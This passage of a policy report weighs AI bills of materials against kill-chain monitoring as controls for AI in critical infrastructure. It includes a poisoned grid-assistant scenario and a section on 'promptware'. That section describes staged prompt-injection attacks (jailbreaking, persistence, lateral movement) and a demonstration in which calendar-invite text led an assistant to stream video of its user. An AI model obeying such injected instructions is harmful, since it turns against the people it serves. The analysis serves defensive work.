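# Kill-chain monitoring and software bills of materials as controls for AI in critical infrastructure

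## AI in industrial control, component lists and attack stages

Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as energy, water, transport, communications and health care, whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, the economy or essential services. Their operators have used statistical models for many years. They are now adding machine-learning models, assistants built on large language models, and software agents that can act on their own. An AI component is any such model, or software built around one, that is part of an infrastructure system.

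Governments and researchers have proposed two controls for AI components. One is a legally required software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the parts in a piece of software, extended to cover models and data. The other is monitoring for the successive stages of an attack, which security specialists call a kill chain. The two proposals come mostly from different bodies with different concerns. Even *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from seven countries, recommends SBOMs in its advice on vendors and covers monitoring in a separate chapter. Under a rival approach, bounded deployment, operators would start by restricting an AI component's permissions, connections and possible consequences.

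### Where AI sits in an industrial network

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that run physical processes, as distinct from office information technology (IT). OT includes building management and fire control systems, but its core is the industrial control system (ICS), which consists of the controllers, sensors and supervisory software that operate a plant or network. A typical controller is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that reads sensors and opens valves or trips breakers according to a stored program.

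Office security practices work poorly in industrial control. A waterworks, for example, cannot stop for an afternoon to test a patch. *SoK*, a 2026 review of 226 sources by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, lists the usual constraints: continuous operation, short testing windows, old equipment, vendors who disclose little, and low tolerance for false alarms.

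The Purdue model divides an industrial network into layers. The lowest layer touches the physical process, and the highest is ordinary business computing. CISA's guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) gives examples of established and potential uses of AI across these layers.

| Purdue level | What is there | Example AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training predictive models or spotting large deviations |
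| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control systems, operator screens | Predictive models that find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Data archives ("historians"), production management systems | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
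| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT, analysis of exported OT data | Language models and agents for business workflows; threat detection across IT and OT data |

Predictive models mostly belong at levels 0 to 3, and language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the operator has exported from the OT network. The two types are very different to secure. A predictive model takes in a narrow set of numbers, such as vibration and temperature readings from a generator, and outputs a number, such as the chance of a failure in the next month. A language model takes in almost any text and produces more text, and its engineers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. An agent also acts on the output.

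Predictive models were also more common than generative ones when US agencies last assessed all their sectors together. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*, a trade-press article from 2024, describes assessments by the federal agencies responsible for the country's 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, mainly in functions that were already partly automated. The Homeland Security document that drew on these assessments added that generative AI might shift the balance in later ones. The count is from early 2024 and is now out of date.

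Vendors now ship some OT devices with AI built in, so a routine equipment purchase can introduce a model at level 1. Some of these devices need an internet connection to work. The levels in the table describe where software runs and don't measure how far the consequences of its output can extend.

### The bill of materials

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the agency published in July with 17 partner agencies to replace a 2021 version, calls an SBOM "a nested inventory, a list of ingredients". It is nested because software parts contain other parts, sometimes many layers down. For each part, the SBOM gives a name, a version, the producer, the licence, identifiers that a program can look up in a database, the part's dependency relationships, and a hash, which is a short fingerprint that is computed from the file and changes if the file does.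 When a researcher reports a flaw in version 2.3 of some library, everyone who runs software can search their SBOMs for that version to find out whether they need to act. If it isn't listed, they should be able to conclude that the flaw does not affect them, but that conclusion may be wrong if the SBOM has missing entries.

All of this developed around ordinary software, which comes in numbered releases and whose known flaws are listed in public databases. CISA applies the same minimum elements to AI software, but says AI systems may need others. It also allows SBOMs to omit files that are not code. An SBOM could therefore leave out a folder of maintenance manuals, even if a language-model assistant reads them before answering and they shape its behaviour as surely as any library does. An AI SBOM, which many sources call an AIBOM, is an SBOM extended to cover models, datasets and AI infrastructure.

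### The kill chain

A kill chain is a model of an attack as a sequence of stages, any of which the defender may detect or interrupt. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a 2011 paper by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin from the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, made the term common in computer security. It criticised tools such as anti-virus for looking only at vulnerabilities, and incident response for assuming that the intruder had already succeeded. The kill chain lets the defender act while the attack is under way. Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®* describes seven steps that adversaries must complete to reach their objective, so breaking any one of them stops the attack. Kill-chain monitoring means collecting signals at each stage and linking them. An odd email to an engineer, a vendor account that logs in on a Sunday and a new program on a workstation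 may each seem unremarkable alone, but in that order and on connected machines they look like an intrusion.

Hutchins and colleagues had in mind "well-resourced and trained adversaries" who ran campaigns over several years. Lockheed Martin similarly defines a threat as "Person(s) with Intent, Opportunity, and Capability". That definition excludes a predictive model that has slowly lost its accuracy, since the model is not a person and has no intent. An attacker with an AI system also may not take years. The SBOM was developed for ordinary software and the kill chain for human intruders. Both may well still work for AI components, but their record elsewhere is not enough to assume so.

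### Three dangers under one name

People use "AI risk to infrastructure" to mean at least three things. According to Industrial Cyber, the US Department of Homeland Security's April 2024 guidelines separate them: attacks that use AI, attacks that target AI systems, and failures in the design or implementation of AI.

Attackers can use AI against a plant that has no AI of its own. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory from the US National Security Agency and four other federal bodies, describes attackers who use AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, to probe American industrial controllers in energy, water and other sectors. The agencies warn that AI sharply cuts the expertise and time such attacks require. They judge that the attackers are probably still exploring and preparing for later disruption.

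An attacker may instead tamper with an AI component, whether the model, its data or the software around it. The attacker might plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Thapa and colleagues point out that a model with a backdoor can pass standard validation if the test data never contains the trigger. The attacker might also use prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that a language model reads so that the model follows them. Prompt injection does not change the model's files.

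CISA also describes several ways an AI component can do harm with no attacker present. A model can drift, growing less accurate as the plant changes and new readings stop resembling the training data. A language model can hallucinate, producing a false but convincing answer. A detection model can raise so many false alarms that operators lose time to needless shutdowns or are distracted into making mistakes.

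The US Department of Energy's list instead has four categories, because it treats compromise of the AI supply chain separately, according to Dark Reading's *Feds*, a 2024 news report. Supply chain compromise is better understood as a way for an attacker to tamper with an AI component than as another kind of harm, but the separate category is useful because this is the route that a bill of materials most directly addresses.

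The distinction matters because people often use evidence about one danger to argue about another. The campaign against Siemens controllers is a good reason to patch controllers, take them off the internet and watch the traffic that reaches them. It hardly justifies making vendors list their training datasets, since the plants under attack may contain no AI components. Drift is a good reason to check a model's accuracy every month, but it isn't evidence of whether a security team could spot an intruder.

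In the control room, a wrong reading from a model looks the same whether the cause is a worn sensor, a changed process or sabotage. An operator may have to respond before anyone knows which of these caused it.

### A grid assistant that gives bad advice

Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which these problems occur together. They call it realistic but concede that there is still little evidence on how AI failures spread between infrastructure systems.

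A transmission operator, the company that runs a region's high-voltage lines, buys an AI assistant from a vendor. Staff use it to triage incidents, plan maintenance and support operating decisions. The assistant bases its answers on information it retrieves from engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout, vendor advisories and internal procedures. An attacker then corrupts one of these sources, a model update, or the channel that delivers documentation.

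Later, when the grid is under stress, an operator asks the assistant for help. It recommends opening or closing particular breakers to reroute power (a switching action). The recommendation is unsafe but plausible, and it looks consistent with procedure. The operator is short of time, tired of alarms and working from incomplete information, and accepts it. The action can change protection settings or assumptions about power flows in ways that put more strain on neighbouring systems, even though the attacker may not have broken into any grid equipment. Other tools may then reuse the same wrong information, which slows containment and recovery.

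The assistant does not fit into a single level of the Purdue table. Language models mostly belong at levels 4 and 5, but advising operators is a level 3 use, and the breakers that move as a result are at level 0. Even if the network between those levels is well defended and the assistant has no permission to send commands, a bad instruction still reaches the breakers because a person reads it on a screen and carries it out.

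For the two controls, what matters is what the assistant is made of. Thapa and colleagues define the AI supply chain broadly enough to include labelling pipelines, hardware and cloud providers, but four parts are enough to follow the case:

- The hosted model, meaning the trained weights, which run on servers belonging to the vendor or a cloud provider. The vendor can update it without anyone at the grid company touching a machine.
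- The retrieval documents: manuals, tickets, grid notes, advisories and procedures. Many people write these, some of them outside the company, and a ticket can change several times in a day.
- The software libraries that fetch documents, assemble the text for the model and pass back its answer. These are ordinary software with ordinary version numbers.
- The connections to tools, such as the ticket system or a store of grid data, along with the permissions that decide whether the assistant may only read from them or also write.

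Small changes to the story change the type of danger. If the attacker used a language model to write a convincing false advisory, the attack would both use AI and target an AI component. If there was no attacker, and the assistant retrieved a grid note that nobody had updated since a line went out for repair, the operator would see a similar recommendation and could make a similar mistake.

The two controls would apply to this event at different times and involve different people. The vendor produces an SBOM when it releases a version of the software, perhaps months before the event, and someone at the grid company has to receive it and check it against reports of new flaws. A changed document is not a new software version, so it would not prompt a new SBOM. Monitoring runs continuously, so it might detect the change as it happens. But if the attacker broke in at the firm that supplies the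 documentation, the early stages took place on a network that the grid company does not monitor, and the final stage is an authorised employee taking a permitted action. The vendor, the security analyst and the operator each hold part of the evidence, but only the operator is present when the breakers move.

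## The case for requiring a bill of materials for AI components

The vendor of the grid assistant knows, or could find out, which model and libraries the product uses, but the grid company may know little more than the product's name and version number. People who want to require AI SBOMs argue that an operator can't manage the risks of a component without knowing what it contains, and that most vendors won't document this unless they are required to.

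*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, makes this argument most fully. Allan Friedman led much of the US government's work on SBOMs, first at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Department of Commerce, and then at CISA until July 2025. He also has a commercial interest in the subject because he joined NetRise, a supply chain security company. Townsend, a contributor to the trade outlet SecurityWeek, quotes him praising the company's tools.

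The memo gives strategic, economic and operational reasons for the requirement. Organisations already treat their software suppliers as a source of risk, and Friedman and Leiserson want them to treat suppliers of models and data the same way. Buyers who can see where a model came from can prefer a well-sourced one, which gives suppliers a reason to improve. When somebody finds a flaw, an operator with a bill of materials can quickly check whether its systems are exposed. The operational reason is the easiest to test, because software has already had several such emergencies.

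### From Heartbleed to the G7 list

The software industry borrowed the bill of materials, a list of every part in a product, from manufacturing. Atlantic Council's *The cases for using the SBOMs we build*, a think-tank paper from about 2022, traces one of today's formats to 2011 and the policy interest to emergencies such as Heartbleed in 2014. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that let attackers extract sensitive information. US officials asked federal agencies to find the websites that used OpenSSL, but the library was also in mobile devices, embedded hardware and conference-call systems, where it was much harder to find.

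NTIA published the first US minimum elements for an SBOM in July 2021. Friedman explained the reasoning on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), saying that suppliers can't provide everything, so they need to know what they must provide. An agreed minimum also gave toolmakers something to build towards and let people using the lists know what to expect in them.

Two years later CISA argued that AI is software, so SBOMs should cover models and their dependencies, including data. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies took up the idea in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*, which Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) posted in June 2025. On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group followed it with *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements*. Italy and Germany led the work, collaborating with the agencies of the other five G7 countries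 and the European Commission. When CISA replaced the 2021 US minimum elements two months later, it added nothing specific to AI and referred readers to the G7 document.

### The seven clusters

The G7 document lists 50 elements in seven clusters, though Friedman and Leiserson count 48. These are in addition to the elements of an ordinary SBOM.

The metadata cluster records who wrote the list, which tool they used, when they last changed it and at what stage of the product's life they produced it. It can also include a digital signature. An operator can use these details to judge how far to rely on the list. For example, a list that the vendor generated from source code before building the product may differ from one that an outsider made by scanning the finished program.

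System-level properties cover the product as a whole, including its components, its intended use and the flow of data between its parts. The grid company could use this cluster to find out whether the assistant sends grid notes to an outside service and whether the vendor uses operators' questions to improve the model.

The models cluster is the largest, with 13 elements. It gives each model's name, version, producer and hash, along with its architecture, training methods and known limitations. It also records lineage, meaning the earlier model that this one was derived from. If a laboratory announces that someone has tampered with one of its models, the operator can check whether the assistant uses that model or one derived from it.

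For each dataset, the dataset cluster records the contents, source, collection and labelling methods, licence and sensitivity. An operator can then check whether a model was trained on data since found to be corrupt. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance* (2026), a notice from the US water sector's information-sharing body, points to another use, identifying models or datasets that may contain sensitive information. The G7's examples are mostly training and evaluation datasets. Friedman and Leiserson explicitly add the data that a system retrieves while running. This matters for the grid assistant because the attacker in that story could have corrupted a manual or a ticket.

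The infrastructure cluster has only two elements. One lists the software needed to run the system, such as firmware and third-party libraries, and the other links to a hardware bill of materials if there is one. An operator would look here after the announcement of an ordinary flaw in a software library, which is probably the most common reason to open the file.

Under security properties, the supplier describes its protections, such as access controls and defences against prompt injection, and names any certifications. The cluster also includes a link to a database of the system's known vulnerabilities, so that the operator knows where to find the supplier's notices in an emergency.

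The last cluster is key performance indicators, which include scores for resistance to manipulation as well as everyday figures such as uptime and response time. An operator could use these to check whether the system performs in service as the supplier said it would.

The working group also considered an element for a system's level of autonomy. It recognised that this could help an operator assess the damage from a compromise, but left it out, noting that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy differently, for example through safety requirements. The omission is unfortunate for critical infrastructure, because an operator who has just learned that a model is compromised will want to know immediately whether it can act without a person.

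In Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, Friedman liked many of the clusters but called many of them hard to measure or define consistently across organisations. The memo also objects to the title, because a minimum ought to be a floor and the G7 document says that its minimum elements are not mandatory. Friedman and Leiserson propose a shorter starting list of names, versions, suppliers, licences, lineage and means of checking integrity, and would leave out items such as security controls until people agree on what the terms mean. The shorter version looks better for an operator who has to search hundreds of lists in an afternoon, because a program can compare version numbers but can't do much with a paragraph about the supplier's safeguards.

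### Formats, hashes and VEX

Two file formats are widely used. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, and SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation. Both are international standards, and both projects have extended their formats to cover AI models and datasets.

A CycloneDX file is mainly a list of components, each with a type. GitHub's *Minimum Elements*, a developer's draft mapping from an earlier BSI proposal to CycloneDX, shows how AI parts fit in. A model has the type "machine-learning-model" and carries a model card, a short description of its training and limits. A dataset has the type "data". The entry for a model in the grid assistant might begin like this, with invented names and a shortened hash:

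```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "GridLM",
  "version": "2026-09-14",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c..." }],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      { "type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "OpenBase", "version": "3" }
    ]
  }
}
```

SPDX can hold much the same information. It treats models and datasets as special kinds of software package and connects them with named relationships, such as "trained on". In either format, a program can follow the links from a product to its model, and then to the earlier models it was derived from.

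The bill of materials includes a hash because names are unreliable. Friedman and Leiserson warn that different organisations may reuse or shorten a model's name. A hash is computed from the file itself, so an operator with its own copy of the model can recompute it and confirm that it has the listed file. A customer of a hosted model can't do this, because the file is on somebody else's server.

A hash also matches only exact copies. A fine-tuned copy of a model has a different hash from the original even if it has inherited all the original's faults, so a search must also use the lineage entry to find it.

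A product can contain a flawed part without being vulnerable, since it may never use the faulty function. The supplier can use the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) format to state whether a known flaw in a listed part affects the product. A VEX statement names the product, its version and the flaw, and gives one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. Suppliers usually publish it in a separate file from the SBOM, because discovering a flaw doesn't change the product's list of parts. Shared identifiers link the two. A supplier can also include the statement in a fuller security notice in the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), which is machine-readable too.

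Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft, writing for the industry group SAFECode, recommends that developers generate an AI SBOM after preparing the data, after training, at deployment and whenever the model, its data or its dependencies change. An outsider can also compile one from a model's public documentation and files. Ngo warns that for a closed model the list may contain only the vendor's name, a version and a hash.

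### An AI SBOM for the grid assistant

The table is a shortened AI SBOM for the assistant. The product names, versions and hashes are invented, except for the name of PHP, a programming language.

| Part | Version and producer | Identifier or hash | Relationships and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridAssist, the whole product | 4.2, the vendor | Vendor's product code | Includes the parts below; for advice to control-room staff |
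| GridLM, the hosted model | 2026-09-14, the vendor | SHA-256 9f2c... | Fine-tuned from OpenBase |
| OpenBase, the original model | 3, an outside laboratory | SHA-256 41be... | Training data: withheld by the laboratory |
| Incident reports | March 2026, the vendor | SHA-256 c07a... | Used to fine-tune GridLM; confidential |
| Retrieval documents | Copy of 1 October 2026, many authors | Hash of the whole collection | GridAssist searches these before answering |
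| Document search library | 2.3.1, an open-source project | `pkg:pypi/docsearch@2.3.1` | Finds passages and passes them to GridLM |
| Document portal | 1.8, the vendor | Vendor's product code | Staff upload manuals here; includes PHP |
| PHP | 8.3.31, the PHP project | `cpe:2.3:a:php:php:8.3.31` | Part of the document portal |
| Ticket system connection | 5, a software company | Service address | Can read and write |
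| Grid data connection | 2, the grid company | Service address | Can only read |
| Security notices | The vendor | Web link | VEX statements and CSAF notices |

Most of these rows would look familiar to anyone who has read an ordinary SBOM. The OpenBase row has a labelled gap. CISA asks SBOM authors to distinguish between information they don't have and information they are withholding, so the grid company at least learns that the laboratory won't disclose its training data, and can ask why or buy something else.

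The retrieval row is the weakest because the documents keep changing after they are copied. Friedman and Leiserson accept that an AI SBOM cannot capture the state of a changing system at a particular moment. A later section discusses whether the other rows can stay accurate for much longer.

### When somebody announces a flaw

The usual example is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free Java library that programs use to keep logs. The flaw became public in December 2021. If an attacker could get a particular line of text into a log, perhaps by typing it into a login box, the library could fetch and run the attacker's code. The project released a fix quickly, but many organisations did not know whether they had Log4j, because it was often part of a component inside a product they had bought.

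Log4Shell is good evidence that lists are needed but much weaker evidence that they work, since few were in use at the time. The US minimum elements were only five months old. Atlantic Council cites a Linux Foundation survey from early 2022 in which fewer than half the organisations were using SBOMs, and considers that figure optimistic because many respondents were Linux Foundation members. The 2021 elements also covered only a product's top-level dependencies, so a vendor could have followed them fully and still left out a copy of Log4j two layers down. CISA's 2026 version covers the deeper layers too.

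A closer test came on 21 October 2026, when the PHP project issued emergency fixes for two flaws known together as PHP2Shell. Knake (2026) points out in *PHP2Shell* that PHP runs the control pages of cameras, routers and building controls as well as websites, and that the owners of those devices have to wait for the manufacturer to supply a fix. The grid company in the example has PHP in its document portal, so its staff would take these steps.

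Staff learn what to look for when the flaws are announced. The announcement from ZAP (2026), a free tool for testing web security, said the flaws let an attacker run code without logging in. It listed the fixed PHP versions as 8.5.12, 8.4.27, 8.3.36 and 8.2.35, and warned that the PHP project would not repair 8.1 or older versions.

A program searches the company's SBOMs for earlier versions of PHP and finds 8.3.31 in the document portal, so nobody has to remember that the portal uses PHP. *We Thought We Had No PHP. We Were Wrong* (cl0qsearch, 2026) describes how a small search company saw no sign of PHP on its public website and nearly declared itself unaffected before it found PHP active on two machines. A vendor's SBOM might not have helped there, though. The post attributes such surprises to causes like a package installed for a test or a handler left on after a migration, which no supplier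 would list. The search company also needed an inventory of its own machines.

The SBOM shows that GridAssist 4.2 contains the flawed version, but not where the company has installed GridAssist. To find the affected sites, the staff also need an equipment register that records which product version runs in each control room. The G7 group similarly says that an AI SBOM is not sufficient alone and has to connect to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

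The vendor now has to say whether the flaw matters in its product, which can take a while. *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that vendors were still checking their products a day after the fix, while governments were urging everyone to patch immediately. By 26 October, Siemens, Schneider Electric, ABB and others had confirmed that some of their products were affected (Kovacs, 2026, *Industrial Vendors Check Products for PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*). On 2 November, CERT@VDE, a site that publishes security notices for industrial suppliers, posted *WAGO* (2026), about the German manufacturer's industrial controllers. The notice listed the affected models and versions, came with a CSAF file, and explained that a controller was exposed if it ran an affected version of PHP and had its built-in web server switched on. An operator couldn't learn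 about the second condition from an SBOM.

The supplier's statement can also correct a false alarm. Linux distributions often add a security fix to an older version of a program without adopting the new version number. A search by version number would then flag a copy of PHP that already has the fix, and the supplier can clear it by marking it "fixed".

If the vendor has a fix, the company installs it at the next opportunity, which in an industrial network may be weeks away. In the meantime, the company can shut down the portal or block outside access to it, and the assistant could keep working from the documents it already has.

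Another notice from 2 November, CERT@VDE's *Two critical PHP vulnerabilities in several Festo Didactic products* (2026), shows why a bill of materials should include the components inside each package. It covers two products deployed with xampp, a package that bundles a web server with PHP. A search for PHP would have missed both products if their bills of materials had listed xampp but not its contents.

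With a poisoned model, the sequence starts the same way but then gets harder. Suppose the laboratory behind OpenBase announces that someone tampered with version 3. A search for the hash finds anyone who runs the original file, but it takes a search of the lineage entries to find GridLM, which has a different hash. The vendor then has to work out whether GridLM inherited the problem, which could take much longer than checking a version of PHP, and there may be no patch to install. The company might go back to an earlier GridLM that the vendor built on another model, or turn the assistant off and have staff look things up themselves. All of this depends on somebody having already discovered the tampering. A later section covers whether a list can help to discover it.

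CISA says that SBOMs significantly improve response time, and ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a web page from France's cybersecurity agency, says that AI SBOMs reduce it. Neither gives a figure, and there seems to be no published measurement of the time saved, for AI components or for ordinary software. The PHP emergency provides a rough upper limit for one case. WAGO's notice came 12 days after the fix. A customer with a complete list could have seen on the first day that its controllers contained PHP and switched off their web servers, so the list would have saved it at most 12 days, or nothing if it already knew about the PHP. The saving is plausibly large for operators with hundreds of products and poor records, but the proponents have not shown this.

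### Why the proponents want a requirement

Despite the benefits that proponents claim for these lists, buyers mostly haven't demanded them and suppliers mostly haven't competed to provide them. The proponents' explanation is economic. A supplier that documents its models and data has to pay for the work and may reveal something embarrassing. Buyers who can't see inside any of the products can't tell that this supplier was more careful than the rest, so they have little reason to pay it more. On the podcast, Friedman describes the result as a chicken-and-egg problem, in which nobody asks for lists that nobody has, so nobody makes them.

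An employee of an aircraft manufacturer told Josh Bressers, the podcast's host, that the company was struggling to get SBOMs because its suppliers were refusing to provide them. Bressers thinks they refuse because their contracts don't require SBOMs. Bressers used to hope that firms would produce them because it was the right thing to do, but now thinks that won't happen without regulation. The story is second-hand, and Bressers works for a company that sells an SBOM product. Bressers also sees more customers starting to put SBOMs into contracts. Still, if an aircraft manufacturer can't get SBOMs by asking, a small water utility is unlikely to do better.

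AI makes the imbalance worse. Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest model developers treat their training data and lineage as trade secrets, so this information is most often missing for the most widely used models. They would still keep those fields in the list and have suppliers mark them as unknown or undisclosed, hoping that visible gaps and customer pressure will change what suppliers consider normal.

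The G7 agencies' document creates no requirements, and CISA only advises organisations to request SBOMs. Friedman and Leiserson do want a mandate, but in stages. At first, a rule or contract would oblige producers to know what is in their AI products, respond to new risks, answer customers' questions and record what they don't know. The payment card industry's security standard sets a precedent by requiring an inventory of the third-party components in custom software. During this first stage, a working group of suppliers, customers and researchers would settle the minimum elements of an AI SBOM. Producers would have to provide one only after that, on a timetable announced in advance.

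The staging is meant to avoid two opposite dangers. If governments demanded AI SBOMs now, before anyone has agreed on the contents, vendors would have to prepare different lists for different customers, and the industry would be more likely to fight the idea than to help improve it. But if governments only ever required producers to keep records internally, customers would have to take producers' word that the records exist. Friedman sees this happening already with hardware. A US law stops the government from buying from contractors that use chips from three Chinese manufacturers, but Friedman says compliance currently amounts to a "pinky swear", because nobody can yet trace chips well enough to check.

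Internal records would also have been of limited use to an operator during the PHP emergency. Its staff would have had to write to every vendor and wait for replies while the vendors were still checking their own products. The memo objects to its own first stage for much the same reason: users should have the information before a threat emerges. But under its plan, the grid company would have only the right to ask for that information until the working group finished, and the memo admits that building consensus without a deadline is always hard.

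## The case for monitoring by attack stage

A bill of materials is most useful after somebody has announced a flaw. An attacker who targets the grid assistant might use an unannounced flaw, or might need no software flaw at all, only a stolen password and an altered manual. Supporters of kill-chain monitoring argue that such an attacker still has to take several steps, and that each step gives the defender another chance to notice the attack.

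The defender also has to link those steps, which can require a long memory. The first signs of an intruder may come weeks or months before the later ones (Li and Zhu, 2025, *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*).

### Lockheed Martin's seven stages

Hutchins and colleagues divide an intrusion into these stages:

1. Reconnaissance. The attacker researches possible targets, for example from mailing lists and conference proceedings.
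2. Weaponisation. The attacker hides a remote-access program and the code to exploit a flaw in an ordinary-looking file, such as a PDF.
3. Delivery. The file reaches the target. Between 2004 and 2010, Lockheed Martin mostly saw email attachments, websites and USB sticks.
4. Exploitation. The attacker's code runs, either through a software flaw or because a user has fallen for a trick.
5. Installation. The code installs a program that lets the attacker come back.
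6. Command and control. The infected machine contacts a server that the attacker runs, and the attacker can now type commands.
7. Actions on objectives. The attacker steals or alters data, or moves on to another machine.

An analyst who detects an intrusion at the sixth stage can assume that the first five succeeded. Hutchins and colleagues want the analyst to reconstruct those stages, because a company that doesn't know how a malicious file arrived can't block the next one sent the same way. Reconstruction works because attackers reuse their tools to save money. In the paper's example, a group attacks in December with a "zero-day", an exploit for a previously undisclosed flaw. It returns in March with the same exploit but a new way of delivering the file. The defenders learned enough from the first attack that at least one of their countermeasures still works. To get past them, the group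 would have to change every stage at once, which costs much more than finding one new flaw.

The paper also matches the stages to sources of evidence. Website statistics may show reconnaissance, and an alert employee may spot the delivery. Sensors on the machine can detect exploitation and installation, network sensors can detect command and control, and an audit log can record what the attacker finally did.

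The best-known success story comes from Lockheed Martin, which invented the kill chain. Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013) describes an intruder the company found in its network in 2011, a few months after a breach at RSA, the maker of the SecurID login system. The intruder was using valid credentials, and staff at first thought it was a new colleague. "We almost missed it," said Steve Adegbite, the company's director of cybersecurity. The article credits the kill chain with stopping the attack, but this is the company's account of its own method. The case also shows how little evidence defenders have when an attacker logs in like an employee.

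Other security specialists have since revised the model. Microsoft describes two successors: MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques that doesn't put them in a fixed order, and the unified kill chain of 2017, which has 18 stages.

### Harming a plant takes a second attack

An intruder who wants a company's files is nearly finished once inside the network. Damaging a plant takes much more work, according to *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015), a paper from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Engineers design each control system around a particular process and surround it with safety systems. The attacker has to understand both well enough to cause a predictable effect and get around the protections.

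Assante and Lee divide the attack into two parts. The first resembles Lockheed Martin's kill chain. The attacker plans, gets in, sets up a way to send commands, and then explores the network and copies what is useful. In the second, the attacker develops an attack for that specific plant, tests it on similar equipment, and only then delivers it. They conclude that control networks are easier to defend than office networks if the owner keeps them off the internet and puts the safety systems on a separate network.

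Their two case studies show the difference. The group behind Havex, a remote-access program, collected information from thousands of industrial sites over at least three years. One method was to plant infected installers on control system vendors' websites, so that engineers carried the program into protected networks. By 2015 nobody had found evidence that the group began the second part. The attackers behind Stuxnet completed both parts, and wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant after what may have been years of gathering information.

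The second part is of limited help to a defender because a careful attacker develops and tests the attack elsewhere using stolen data, which Assante and Lee admit is especially difficult to detect. They suggest that governments might notice somebody buying unusual industrial equipment, but a grid company can't. The company's realistic chances to detect the attack therefore come during the first part, which may last a long time, and when the attack arrives. But the attacker can skip the first part if the control equipment is on the internet or if a supplier has already lost the relevant information.

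An AI assistant may reduce the defenders' remaining advantage. The grid assistant searches manuals, grid notes and procedures, so an intruder who can question it has much of the necessary knowledge in one place. An intruder who only needs the assistant to give bad advice doesn't have to learn to operate the breakers, because a trained operator will do that.

### Promptware

Neither of these models includes a step in which a machine reads a document and follows instructions in it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a seven-stage chain for attacks that include this step. It calls them promptware, meaning malicious software that consists of instructions to a language model. Prompt injection is only the first stage.

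In initial access, the attacker's text enters the model's input, either directly or through a web page, email or document. The next stage is privilege escalation by jailbreaking, which means getting the model to do something it was trained or instructed not to do. The attacker may then use the model for reconnaissance, to find out which files and tools it can reach. In Lockheed Martin's chain, reconnaissance comes before the break-in.

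Persistence means the text survives the session, in the assistant's long-term memory or in a document the assistant will retrieve again. If the assistant also fetches new instructions from the internet, the attacker has command and control. Lateral movement spreads the attack to other applications, devices or people. The last stage is again the attacker's objective. Reconnaissance is optional, as is command and control, and according to the paper, attackers may skip or merge other stages too.

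*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), a shorter essay on the same model, describes a demonstration attack on Google Assistant. Researchers hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, which stayed in the user's workspace. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant read the title, and the instructions led it to open Zoom and stream video of the user. The researchers did not need reconnaissance or command and control.

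Brodt and colleagues analysed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. Their abstract says that at least 21 crossed four or more attack stages, but their table of results adds up to 22: none of the three from 2023, seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and 2026. (Their introduction says 15, which matches the count for 2025 and 2026 alone.) No attack crossed more than five stages.

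These figures are good evidence that multi-stage attacks on language models are possible, but weaker evidence of how common they are, because the cases were selected for their prominence and many were demonstrations by security researchers, who have a reason to show longer chains each year. The targets were products such as chatbots, office assistants and coding tools, and none was a utility's system.

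Schneier and colleagues don't think anyone can fix prompt injection in current language models, so they argue that defenders should assume the first stage will succeed and concentrate on interrupting the later ones. Existing defences mostly focus on the early stages instead. Brodt and colleagues found many for the first two stages, but only three types that work against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance.

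There is still no standard list of attack stages for AI. For example, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) use six in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, which examines 470 security advisories about one popular open-source agent. One stage is "context manipulation", in which the attacker changes what the model treats as true without running any code. They argue that MITRE ATT&CK has no equivalent. A company that buys two monitoring products may therefore get alarms that use different stages and names.

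### ChainWatch

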